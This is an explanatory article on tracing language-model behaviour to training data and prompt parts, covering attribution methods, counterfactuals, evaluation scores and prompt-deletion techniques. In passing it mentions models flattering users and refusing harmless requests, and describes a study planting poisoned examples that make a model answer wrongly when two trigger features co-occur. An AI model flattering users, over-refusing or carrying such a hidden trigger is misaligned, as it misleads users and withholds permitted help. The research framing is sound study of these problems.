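# Tracing what AI models say to their training data and prompts

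## How training data and prompts shape what a model says

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on the data its developer trained it on and on the prompt, which is the text it is given when it is used. Explaining an odd answer, or a habit that runs through thousands of answers, requires looking at both. OpenAI, for example, once had to find out why its models kept bringing up goblins. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, and context attribution means estimating how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output.

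### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model processes text, a small program splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, digits, or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The diameter of the Moon is 3," a good model might give "475" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens (these probabilities are invented). The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

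The numbers that turn a sequence into probabilities are the model's parameters, usually written θ. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. If x is the prompt, D the training data and y an output made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole output is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(y | x; θ(D)) = p(y₁ | x; θ(D)) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ(D)) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}; θ(D))

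Writing θ(D) instead of θ shows that the parameters depend on the training data, but it simplifies slightly. The parameters also depend on the random starting values, the order of the examples and the settings of the training run, so two runs on identical data end with somewhat different parameters. This makes attribution harder, because the effect of a single document can easily be smaller than the difference between two such runs.

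Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and that measure is the loss. For text it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In the notation of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one training example z, and basic training looks for the parameters that make the average over all n examples small:

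L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁; θ) + … + ℓ(z_n; θ)]

Training data shapes a model through the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each example therefore makes tiny changes to the same parameters that all the other examples change. The finished parameters don't record which example caused which change, so researchers have to work out the origin of a behaviour afterwards.

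### Two routes to an output

Deleting a sentence from the prompt and running the model again gives the new probabilities in seconds. The training data affect the probabilities only through the parameters θ, so calculating exactly what they would be if a document had not been in the data requires training the model again without it.

Retraining a model to measure the effect of one document is expensive even for models of moderate size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Nobody will pay that for every document, so investigators mostly have to estimate the effect of training data, whereas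 they can often measure the effect of part of a prompt directly.

A prompt's effect depends on how training has shaped the model's parameters. After only the first stage of training, a model may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper, while the same model after further training will answer it. The prompt and the training data can therefore both be causes of the same output. Which explanation is more useful depends largely on which of the two the investigator can change.

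The prompt includes more than what a user types. Most products start with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from a company that builds on the model. Users often never see it. Earlier turns of the conversation follow. A search system may add retrieved documents. The prompt may also include a few worked examples of the task, which can change what the model does without changing any parameter. When the model calls a tool such as a web search or a calculator, the software inserts the result into the text. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts.

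The model's own output also becomes part of that sequence. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Olmo 3's steps averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt during the last stage of training. When such a model writes its final sentence, much of the text it conditions on is text it wrote.

### The stages of training

The training data D come in several forms, which developers use in successive stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because AI2 published the data for each stage. The amounts below are for Olmo 3 Think 7B, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

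| Stage | What an example consists of | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Running text: web pages, scientific papers and other sources | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining and long-context extension | Selected text for mathematics, code and question answering, then long documents | 100 billion and 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt with an answer to imitate | About 2.27 million examples |
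| Preference training | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt with a way to score answers | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining gives the model its grasp of language and most of its knowledge. The stages after the base model (the last three rows) are called post-training, and they turn a model that continues text into an assistant with a recognisable manner.

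Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different data. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Think, so a phrase Olmo uses may come from DeepSeek. To limit one form of this influence, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mention other developers and added 290 prompts about the model's own identity, out of 2.27 million in total.

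AI2 used a preference training method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the team took the chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B, a capable model, and the rejected answer from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far smaller one. They paired the answers because fine-tuning Olmo further on the larger model's answers alone made its performance worse, while training on the same kind of answers paired with bad ones improved it. What a model learns from an example therefore depends on the example's content, the stage of training, and what it is paired with.

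In reinforcement learning the dataset contains no answer to imitate. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a verifier scores them: a program compares a mathematical result with the reference answer or runs code against tests, and for open-ended conversation another language model acts as judge. The training signal for the i-th answer is its score less the average of its group,

A_i = r(x, y_i) − mean of r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_G)

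where r is the score and G the number of answers. Training makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less so. For attribution this is awkward. The text that moves the parameters does not exist until the run produces it, and it differs from run to run. A released list of prompts is only part of the record, and a full account also needs the answers and the scores.

Developers save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints, and comparing them is an easy first step in any investigation. On AI2's safety benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A longer run of the same reinforcement learning raised the score to 83.6, so the biggest change evidently came late. The comparison shows when the score changed, but it doesn't identify the prompts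 or scoring rule responsible, and the change may depend on things the base model learned much earlier. AI2 deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so even the line between the base model and post-training is less clear than it appears in the table.

### Causes and supporting sources

When a chatbot prints a link under its answer, the linked source may or may not have influenced that answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output. A contributive attribution names a training source that affected the output, judged by comparison with a model trained without that source.

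Their running example is the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with the answer "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page that gives this figure corroborates the answer, whether or not any developer ever trained a model on it. It would corroborate the same answer from a different model equally well, because corroboration is a relation between two pieces of text. A contributive claim depends on how the model would answer if it were retrained without the source. If it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the specific figure is lost. If it would answer "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute in this sense, because the content is unchanged.

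Worledge and colleagues compare this test of meaning with the usual test in attribution methods, which measures the change in loss on the original answer. The two can give different results. Switching from kilometres to metres, for example, could change the loss considerably without changing the claim. Loss is presumably the most common measure because it is much easier to work with mathematically, but a large influence on loss may not affect anything a reader would care about.

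A document can contribute to a model's answer without stating the fact in question. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite work on fact tracing in which influential examples supported an answer through general associations with the people, things or relations involved, without containing the fact asked about. An investigator who searches the training data for sentences that match the output will miss these examples. The opposite mistake is to assume that a matching sentence caused the answer, when a thousand near-copies would have produced the same answer without it. Worledge and colleagues suggest there is a case for calling an output memorised when a training source both matches it exactly and strongly influenced it.

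They reserve "contributive" for training data, but the distinction also applies to prompts. A retrieved document may support an answer that the model would have given without it. The only way to tell is to remove the document and check whether the answer changes.

### What the knowledge is for

Contributive attribution has three main uses in AI safety. The first is diagnosis. When a model flatters its users or refuses harmless requests, attribution can help the developer find which data or which line of the system prompt caused the behaviour. The second is predicting behaviour before a training run or a release, which would be valuable because training on some datasets produces behaviour that nobody would guess from reading them. The third is preventing unwanted behaviour by changing the data or the prompt, instead of filtering the model's outputs.

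Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it, while data that has contributed little so far may become useful later. A ranking of past influence is therefore a poor guide to what to train on next. They also note that a change to the data can work even if the explanation behind it was wrong. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to remove the behaviour, but it should concern one who plans to apply the same explanation to the next model.

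### Who can see the data

All of this requires access to the training data, which most people do not have. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. Five of its 100 criteria concern the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outside party has direct access to it, and whether it is described well enough for someone to replicate it. The average score on these five was 15%, the lowest for any group of criteria. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none of them, and only IBM met all five. Wan and colleagues see copyright litigation as one reason companies disclose so little.

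Developers can release an "open-weight" model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, without publishing its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release open-weight models, but each met only one of the five criteria, by stating the size of the dataset. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

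What outsiders can investigate depends on their access. If they can only send prompts to a commercial model, they can vary the prompt and observe the output. If they have the weights, they can also compute gradients, inspect the model's internal state, and fine-tune the model on their own dataset and trace the effects. They need the pretraining documents to investigate which ones influenced an answer.

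Lack of access to training data can also undermine conclusions about training itself. Suppose reinforcement learning improves a model's score on a mathematics test. If the test questions were already in the midtraining data, the gain may come from recalling old answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite a case of such contamination in which spurious rewards worked as well as correct ones. Someone without the data cannot easily rule out contamination, and none of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlap with its tests.

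Outside research has therefore concentrated on a few fully open models, especially AI2's OLMo series. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six base models and included OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus because their training data are known. The released checkpoints let the researchers follow a change through each stage of post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran part of the training, which only the developer could do with a closed model. The researchers started from AI2's checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at step 1,907,359 and continued training on AI2's data in AI2's order, but replaced some chunks of text with substitutes. They then put the altered model and a control through post-training with the same settings.

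Results from OLMo may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, whose training data are secret and whose post-training is probably quite different. Even OLMo's outputs cannot always be fully traced, because much of its post-training data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose pretraining data are not public.

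## Stating the question and the test of an answer

An investigator with a model, its checkpoints and all its training data can still reach several different answers to "which data caused this behaviour?", each of them correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions, and not only because they approximate badly. They define the influence of a training example on a query (the prompt and output under investigation) as

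I = E[B(θ′) − B(θ)]

where B is a number that measures the behaviour, θ are the model's actual parameters, and θ′ are the parameters it would have had if the example had been treated differently. E is an average over the random differences between training runs. The formula has no value until someone chooses the behaviour measure B, the change to the data, and the training process that leads from the changed data to θ′.

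### Turning a behaviour into a number

Suppose an assistant tends to agree with users who say something false. The simplest way to measure this behaviour is by the log-probability of a fixed reply, such as "Yes, you're right". One pass through the model gives this value exactly, and it changes smoothly with the parameters. But it covers only one wording, so it can fall when the model still agrees but says "Good point" instead.

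Long replies also have lower log-probabilities just because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide by the length. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used this kind of score to compare six prewritten replies to each test item, and took the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice. The model generated no text, so this method shows which of the six replies it favours, but it might never write any of them.

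Averaging over a long reply can also hide the part that matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation and an answer. They had corrupted the answers in 500 examples and the explanations in another 500. They then ranked the training examples with several attribution methods and checked whether the corrupted ones ranked highest, on a scale where a random ranking scores about 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1. When the behaviour measure used only the answer token, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding corrupted answers. When it averaged the loss over the explanation, they scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely better than chance. For corrupted explanations, averaging over the explanation worked better than using the answer token. The model and data stayed the same, so the choice of measure largely determined which bad examples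 the investigator would find.

The difference between two answers' log probabilities, log p(agree) − log p(disagree), cancels anything that makes both more or less probable, and it can't show where the rest of the probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small models to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The gap between the two grew, as intended, so the difference alone would have suggested that the training worked. But both answers can become less probable while the gap grows. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The same thing happened at a larger scale when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

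The third common measure is how often the behaviour occurs. The investigator generates replies to many prompts and has a person or another language model judge each one. This measure is the closest to what a developer cares about, but it is coarse. If the true rate is 20%, a sample of 200 prompts will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, before counting the judge's mistakes. A rate of 20% might mean that the model agrees one time in five on every prompt, or that it always agrees on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, and these patterns probably have different causes. The measured rate can also stay at zero while the probability of a very rare behaviour rises a thousandfold.

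Rates are also a problem for methods that use gradients. *Concept Influence* (2026) requires the behaviour of interest to be a differentiable function of the parameters, and a count of judged replies isn't differentiable. The investigator therefore needs a stand-in, usually a log-probability or a difference, and should check across several checkpoints and prompts that it rises and falls with the rate.

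### Comparing checkpoints and prompts

Two cheap comparisons narrow the search before any attribution method comes in. One holds the prompts fixed and compares checkpoints. The study of first-person reactions did this by taking the share of items on which the trained model chose a given reply and subtracting the share for the same model before training, with the same items and setting. The other comparison holds the model fixed and changes the prompt. Doing both at once gives a 2×2 table. In this invented example, the numbers are the rates at which an assistant endorses a false claim:

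| | User only asks about the claim | User first says they believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 2% |
| After fine-tuning | 2% | 62% |

The fine-tuning has taught the model to agree with stated beliefs, and the behaviour appears only when the prompt states one. How much of the 60-point rise is due to the training data and how much to the prompt? Starting from the top left, adding the fine-tuning changes nothing and then adding the user's belief raises the rate by 60 points, so the prompt accounts for the whole rise. If the belief is added first, the fine-tuning accounts for all of it. Starting from the bottom right, removing either one removes all 60 points, so the two apparent contributions add up to 120 points.

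If the cells had been 2%, 12%, 32% and 42%, every order would have given 10 points to the prompt and 30 to the data. When the causes interact, as they do with the actual numbers, the four cells describe the situation completely and any split is a convention. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would give 30 points to each. That is a fair way to divide credit, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing the fine-tuning data, which would lower the rate by 60 points, not 30.

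Li and colleagues built a real case of this kind by planting 500 poisoned examples in which the training answer was wrong whenever the prompt belonged to a "Review Set" and also mentioned a "calibration protocol". The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of prompts with both features, but stayed about 94% accurate on control prompts that lacked one of them. Without the poisoned examples, the wrong answer appeared in only 5.0% of prompts with both features. Removing either the poisoned examples or one of the prompt features stopped nearly all of the behaviour, so a developer could reasonably call either the data or the prompt the cause.

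### Choosing the unit and the counterfactual

Attribution can score units of very different sizes. Deng and colleagues list tokens, concepts such as key phrases or passages, single examples, groups of examples and whole domains. Matlin and colleagues advise matching the unit to the action the developer could take. If the only practical option is to drop a whole website, for example, there is no need to score its individual sentences. A large unit's score can hide opposing effects, as when half of a website encourages a behaviour and the other half discourages it.

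Adding up the scores of small units does not always give their combined effect. Suppose two documents teach a model the same fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has a removal effect of zero, but a model trained without either document does not learn the fact.

The investigator also has to say what would happen to the unit. Matlin and colleagues separate three counterfactuals, for a behaviour measure f:

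- Removing a document z: f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the parameters after training without z.
- Reweighting it: the derivative of f(θ_ε) with respect to ε at ε = 0, where z counts 1 + ε times in training.
- Replacing one data mixture w with another, w′: f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

Removal is the special case of reweighting in which ε = −1. Estimating its effect by extrapolating from the derivative can be badly wrong, because a derivative describes only tiny changes. If the probability of an answer depends on the weight w of one document as p = w/(w + 0.25), then at the normal weight of 1, p is 0.8 and its derivative is 0.16. Extrapolating to w = 0 predicts that removal would lower p to 0.64, but p would actually fall to zero. The document is essential, but the model has already learned nearly all it can from it, so small changes in its weight make little difference.

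Neither number measures the effect of replacing the document. Replacing it with another copy of the same fact would leave p at 0.8, while replacing it with a text that contradicts the fact might lower p more than deleting it would. Training runs usually have a fixed token budget, so other data has to replace whatever is deleted. Matlin and colleagues therefore count the replacement data and the budget as part of the claim.

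Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in a linear classifier of clothing images, which is simple enough to compute the effects precisely. They ranked training images by the effect of removing them and again by the effect of giving them extra weight, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.980 with a very small extra weight and 0.771 with the largest. In a small neural network, the agreement was close to zero.

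The effect of deleting an example also depends on whether one retrains from fresh random parameters (a cold start) or continues from the finished model (a warm start). Both give the same result for simple models, but generally not for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined why influence functions, which use gradients to estimate an example's effect, often fail to match the result of retraining without that example. Most of the mismatch came from differences in the question, such as which start was assumed, and for most networks the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller.

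### Testing the answer

A proper test of an attribution changes the input and measures the behaviour again. For a prompt, this is an ablation, which removes or masks the attributed part. For training data, it is a retraining test, which retrains the model without the attributed data, measures the behaviour, and compares the result with models trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen data. Many people instead read the top-ranked documents to see if they look relevant. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a useful sanity check that is often subjective and unreliable, because similarity to the output does not fully capture influence on it.

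The random control is needed because removing any data changes a model. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong. Deleting the 10% of examples that the best combination of method and measure ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 3.20 percentage points, whereas deleting a random 10% lowered it. The comparison also needs several runs with different random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and found that their results fell into separate clusters depending on the seed, even when error was measured on a continuous scale. If a single retrained model landed in the other cluster, the difference could easily be mistaken for a large effect of the data.

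A retraining test checks one claim about one set of data. To judge an attribution method in general, researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. They draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For every subset they add up the method's scores for the examples in it, which gives a prediction, and measure the actual behaviour of the model trained on it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements, averaged over queries. Here is an invented calculation with five subsets:

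| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | −1.9 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | −2.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | −1.6 | 3 |
| D | 0.9 | 4 | −0.8 | 5 |
| E | 1.2 | 5 | −1.1 | 4 |

Without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and m is the number of subsets. Four of the five subsets are off by one rank, so the sum of d² is 4 and the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 would mean no relation.

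Real evaluations use far more subsets. *LoRIF* (2026) used 100, each with half of the data, and trained five small GPT-2 models on each, or 500 in all. It also reports a check that needs less compute, the tail-patch score, which measures how much more probable the answer becomes after the finished model is trained a little further on the top-ranked examples. This score agreed well with the LDS for every type of method except one based on similarity. But it tests a different counterfactual, because it adds data to a finished model rather than removing any.

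Random variation between training runs lowers the LDS even when a method is perfectly good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models trained per subset, and λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for a standard image classifier, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24 with one model per subset and 0.39 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, and the same true correlation would appear as 0.48 with five models. Scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable. They also show how to estimate the noise from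 as few as two models per subset and correct for it. This correction reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

The LDS has other limits that more computing would not fix. It depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, and a high LDS does not mean that the predicted sizes are right. It also assumes that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) discusses a case with four groups of data, two of each kind, where the behaviour requires both kinds. Four of the six possible pairs of groups produce the behaviour. By symmetry, though, every group should get the same score, so the two pairs that don't produce the behaviour have the same sum as the four that do. This is the 2×2 problem with two kinds of data in place of data and prompt.

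*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that the LDS also underestimates the influence of examples that teach a common concept. When a concept appears in over half of the data, a model trained on a random subset can still learn it from the remaining examples. The paper proposes checking whether the top-ranked examples contain the concept, which avoids this problem but no longer tests cause.

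### Five kinds of claim

An investigation can support quite different conclusions depending on which of these tests it includes. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed | Attribution scores for a stated measure and counterfactual | That the data will be useful in a later training decision |
| This property of the data explains why | Inspection of content, wording and structure, with rival explanations considered | That the model really depends on that property |
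| The relationship predicts new cases | Predictions checked on evidence not used to make them | That changing the data would have the predicted effect, if the forecast was only of attribution scores |
| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the change will work elsewhere |
| The data shape the model's computation in this way | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | That the account identifies the best data to use in future |

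These aren't steps that everyone must climb in order, and a developer who only wants the behaviour gone can stop at the fourth.

People most often overreach, I'd guess, between the first claim and the second.

Suppose the training examples that score highest as causes of a model's agreement with false claims are mostly customer-service dialogues. The reason might be their politeness, their short replies, or how rarely the agents contradict a customer. The scores fit all three explanations. Retraining without the dialogues would show whether they matter, but it would remove all three properties at once. To test the last explanation, the developer could instead retrain with equally polite and short dialogues in which the agent corrects the customer's mistakes, and measure the rate of agreement again.

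## Removing parts of the prompt to see what mattered

Most context attribution methods repeatedly delete different parts of the prompt, run the same model on what remains, and use the results to score each part.

### Scoring a fixed answer

Suppose an assistant has read an article and answered a question about it. The investigator splits the article into d units, usually sentences, and leaves the question alone. The next step is to delete some of the units and compute the probability that the model now gives to its original answer R, word for word. A list v records the deletion, with 1 for each unit kept and 0 for each unit deleted:

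f(v) = p(R | the units that v keeps, the question)

Scoring the answer R takes a single pass through the model, because the text already exists and the model can score all its tokens at once. To trace one sentence of the answer, the investigator multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and keeps the earlier part of the answer in the model's input.

The alternative is to let the model answer again after each deletion and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a word problem about workers assembling a puzzle, which the model usually answered with 1 hour. Deleting the requirement to convert units changed all five sampled answers, mostly to 60. Deleting the size of the puzzle and the speed of the workers changed only one in five, although the problem can't be solved without them. With no arithmetic left to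 do, the model guessed a small number of hours, usually 1. Scoring a fixed answer has the same weakness when the answer is short and easy to guess.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest score for a unit is its leave-one-out value, which is the fall in the answer's log-probability when that unit alone is missing:

LOO_i = log f(all units) − log f(all units except i)

This takes d + 1 passes for d units. A negative value means the unit made the answer less likely. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) discards the sign when scoring the words of a prompt, because a change in either direction shows that the response depended on the word. That is reasonable for finding every word that mattered, but it mixes words that made the response more likely with words that made it less likely.

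Leave-one-out can mislead badly when units contain the same information, as with training documents that teach the same fact. In an invented example that uses plain probabilities for simplicity, two sentences in an article each state the answer. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with both sentences present, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. The scores add up to 0.04, but deleting both sentences lowers the probability by 0.80.

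The Shapley value, which split the credit between prompt and training data in the earlier 2×2 example, also takes account of what a unit adds when other units are absent. It is a weighted average over every set S of the other units:

φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

With two sentences, each of the two possible sets gets a weight of one half. The first sentence adds 0.78 when the second is absent and 0.02 when it is present, so its Shapley value is (0.78 + 0.02)/2 = 0.40. The second sentence also gets 0.40, and the two values add up to the full 0.80.

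Someone editing the article can rely on the 0.02, because deleting one sentence will make almost no difference. The 0.40 is better for finding out where the answer came from. To stop the model from giving the answer, a developer would have to delete both sentences, and would need to test that deletion directly to see how well it works.

The two scores are more informative together. Suppose instead that the model needs both sentences, as when one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. If the probability is 0.90 with both sentences and 0.10 otherwise, each sentence's Shapley value is 0.40, the same as when either was enough. The leave-one-out value is now 0.80, which distinguishes the two cases.

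Computing exact Shapley values takes one pass for every possible set of units, or 2^d passes for d units. For 20 sentences that is more than a million passes, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets.

### Fitting a formula to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, replace the full set of deletions with a simple formula that predicts their effects. Their method draws random lists v, in which each unit has an even chance of staying, and computes f(v) for each one. It then fits one weight per unit:

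log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

The weights are the attribution scores. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer rather than its probability, because a sum of weights can fall below 0 or above 1, and log-odds can take any value.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also lets the method work with fewer passes than there are units. In theory, the number of passes grows with k × log d, where k is the number of units that matter and d is the total number of units. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 passes for an article of 98 sentences. The same passes can be reused for every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*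 (2025) applies the same method to single tokens.

For the article with two overlapping sentences, fitting all four cases without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of about 2.2. The formula then predicts a probability of 0.96 with both sentences (the true value is 0.90), 0.73 with one (true value 0.88) and 0.23 with neither (true value 0.10). It correctly gives both sentences high weights, but it overstates how much the second adds when the first is already there.

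| Method | Score of each overlapping sentence | What the score is good for | Passes for 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | Predicting the effect of deleting that sentence alone | 99 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.40 | Dividing the whole effect among the sentences | 2^98, or about 3 × 10^29 |
| ContextCite | 2.2 (log-odds) | Predicting the effect of deleting a random half of the sentences | 32 in the example above |

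Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 passes, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. It also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, especially with few passes. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to deletions that leave almost all of the text or almost none of it.

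Such comparisons depend partly on the measure used. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that common measures favour methods built on the same assumptions. For instance, the LDS tests how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, which is what ContextCite is fitted to do. When they tested Qwen3-8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.94 of *AttriBoT* (2024), a fast form of leave-one-out. But deleting the unit that AttriBoT ranked highest lowered the answer's log-probability by 99.75, compared with 61.66 for ContextCite's top-ranked unit.

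### Leave-one-out for long prompts

Even leave-one-out takes a lot of compute when a prompt has thousands of units. AttriBoT reduces the compute needed by scoring large blocks before the sentences inside them, and by running many of the deletions on a smaller proxy model. Smaller proxies give scores that agree less with those of the model under investigation.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values together. They replace the choice between keeping and deleting unit i with a dial w_i that runs from 0 (kept) to 1 (deleted), and use it to scale down the attention that the model pays to the unit. If φ is the answer's log-probability as a function of the dials, its value with unit i deleted is approximately

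φ(0) + ∂φ/∂w_i + ½ ∂²φ/∂w_i² + …

with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. A single backward pass gives the first derivatives for every unit. The second derivatives are harder, because n units have n² of them, in a matrix H, and leave-one-out needs only the n on the diagonal. The solution is to choose a random vector g whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Software can compute the product Hg without ever writing out H. Multiplying entry i of the product by g_i gives

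g_i × (Hg)_i = H_ii g_i² + sum over j ≠ i of H_ij g_i g_j

The first term averages to H_ii and all the others average to zero, so averaging the calculation over several random vectors, called sketches, estimates H_ii. A version with complex random numbers handles the higher derivatives. For the few units with the noisiest estimates, the method actually deletes the unit.

The number of model evaluations grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, where ε is the allowed error, and does not depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee assumes that the higher derivatives shrink quickly, a condition they call stability. With the constants in the proof, reaching an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence would take more than 100,000 sketches, which would save nothing on a prompt of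 ordinary length. But constants in proofs are usually pessimistic, and far fewer sketches may be enough.

The experiment so far is small. Liaw and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model 12 short news items, only one of which contained the answer to the question. They deleted that item directly and estimated the effects of the other 11 with eight sketches, repeating the whole procedure 128 times. The derivatives shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch. They describe the work as a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 items may be faster. A perfect sketch would still give the two overlapping sentences 0.02 each, because it estimates the same quantity with less computation.

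### When a low score is misleading

More copies of a fact make the problem worse. If ten sentences state the answer and any one is enough, each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Random deletion doesn't help much, because it removes all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average. A run of 32 deletions has about a 3% chance of including one that removes them all, so ContextCite will usually score all ten near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the formula against a few random deletions held back from the fitting, but those would almost certainly not remove all ten either. The Shapley value would still divide the credit among the ten sentences. A remedy that needs less computation is to group near-copies into one unit before deleting anything.

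A sentence may also score low because the model can answer from its training alone. Suppose the probability in the two-sentence example had been 0.90 with both sentences, 0.88 with either one removed, and 0.87 with both removed. Leave-one-out would again give each sentence 0.02, but this time the two together would add only 0.03. Running the model once more with the whole article removed distinguishes this case from redundancy, and it's worth doing before any other test.

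Trinh and colleagues studied prior knowledge by adding it to models through fine-tuning. They assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six supporting passages. Three passages came from texts they used for fine-tuning, and three from texts they held back. They ran ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other attribution methods on three models before and after fine-tuning.

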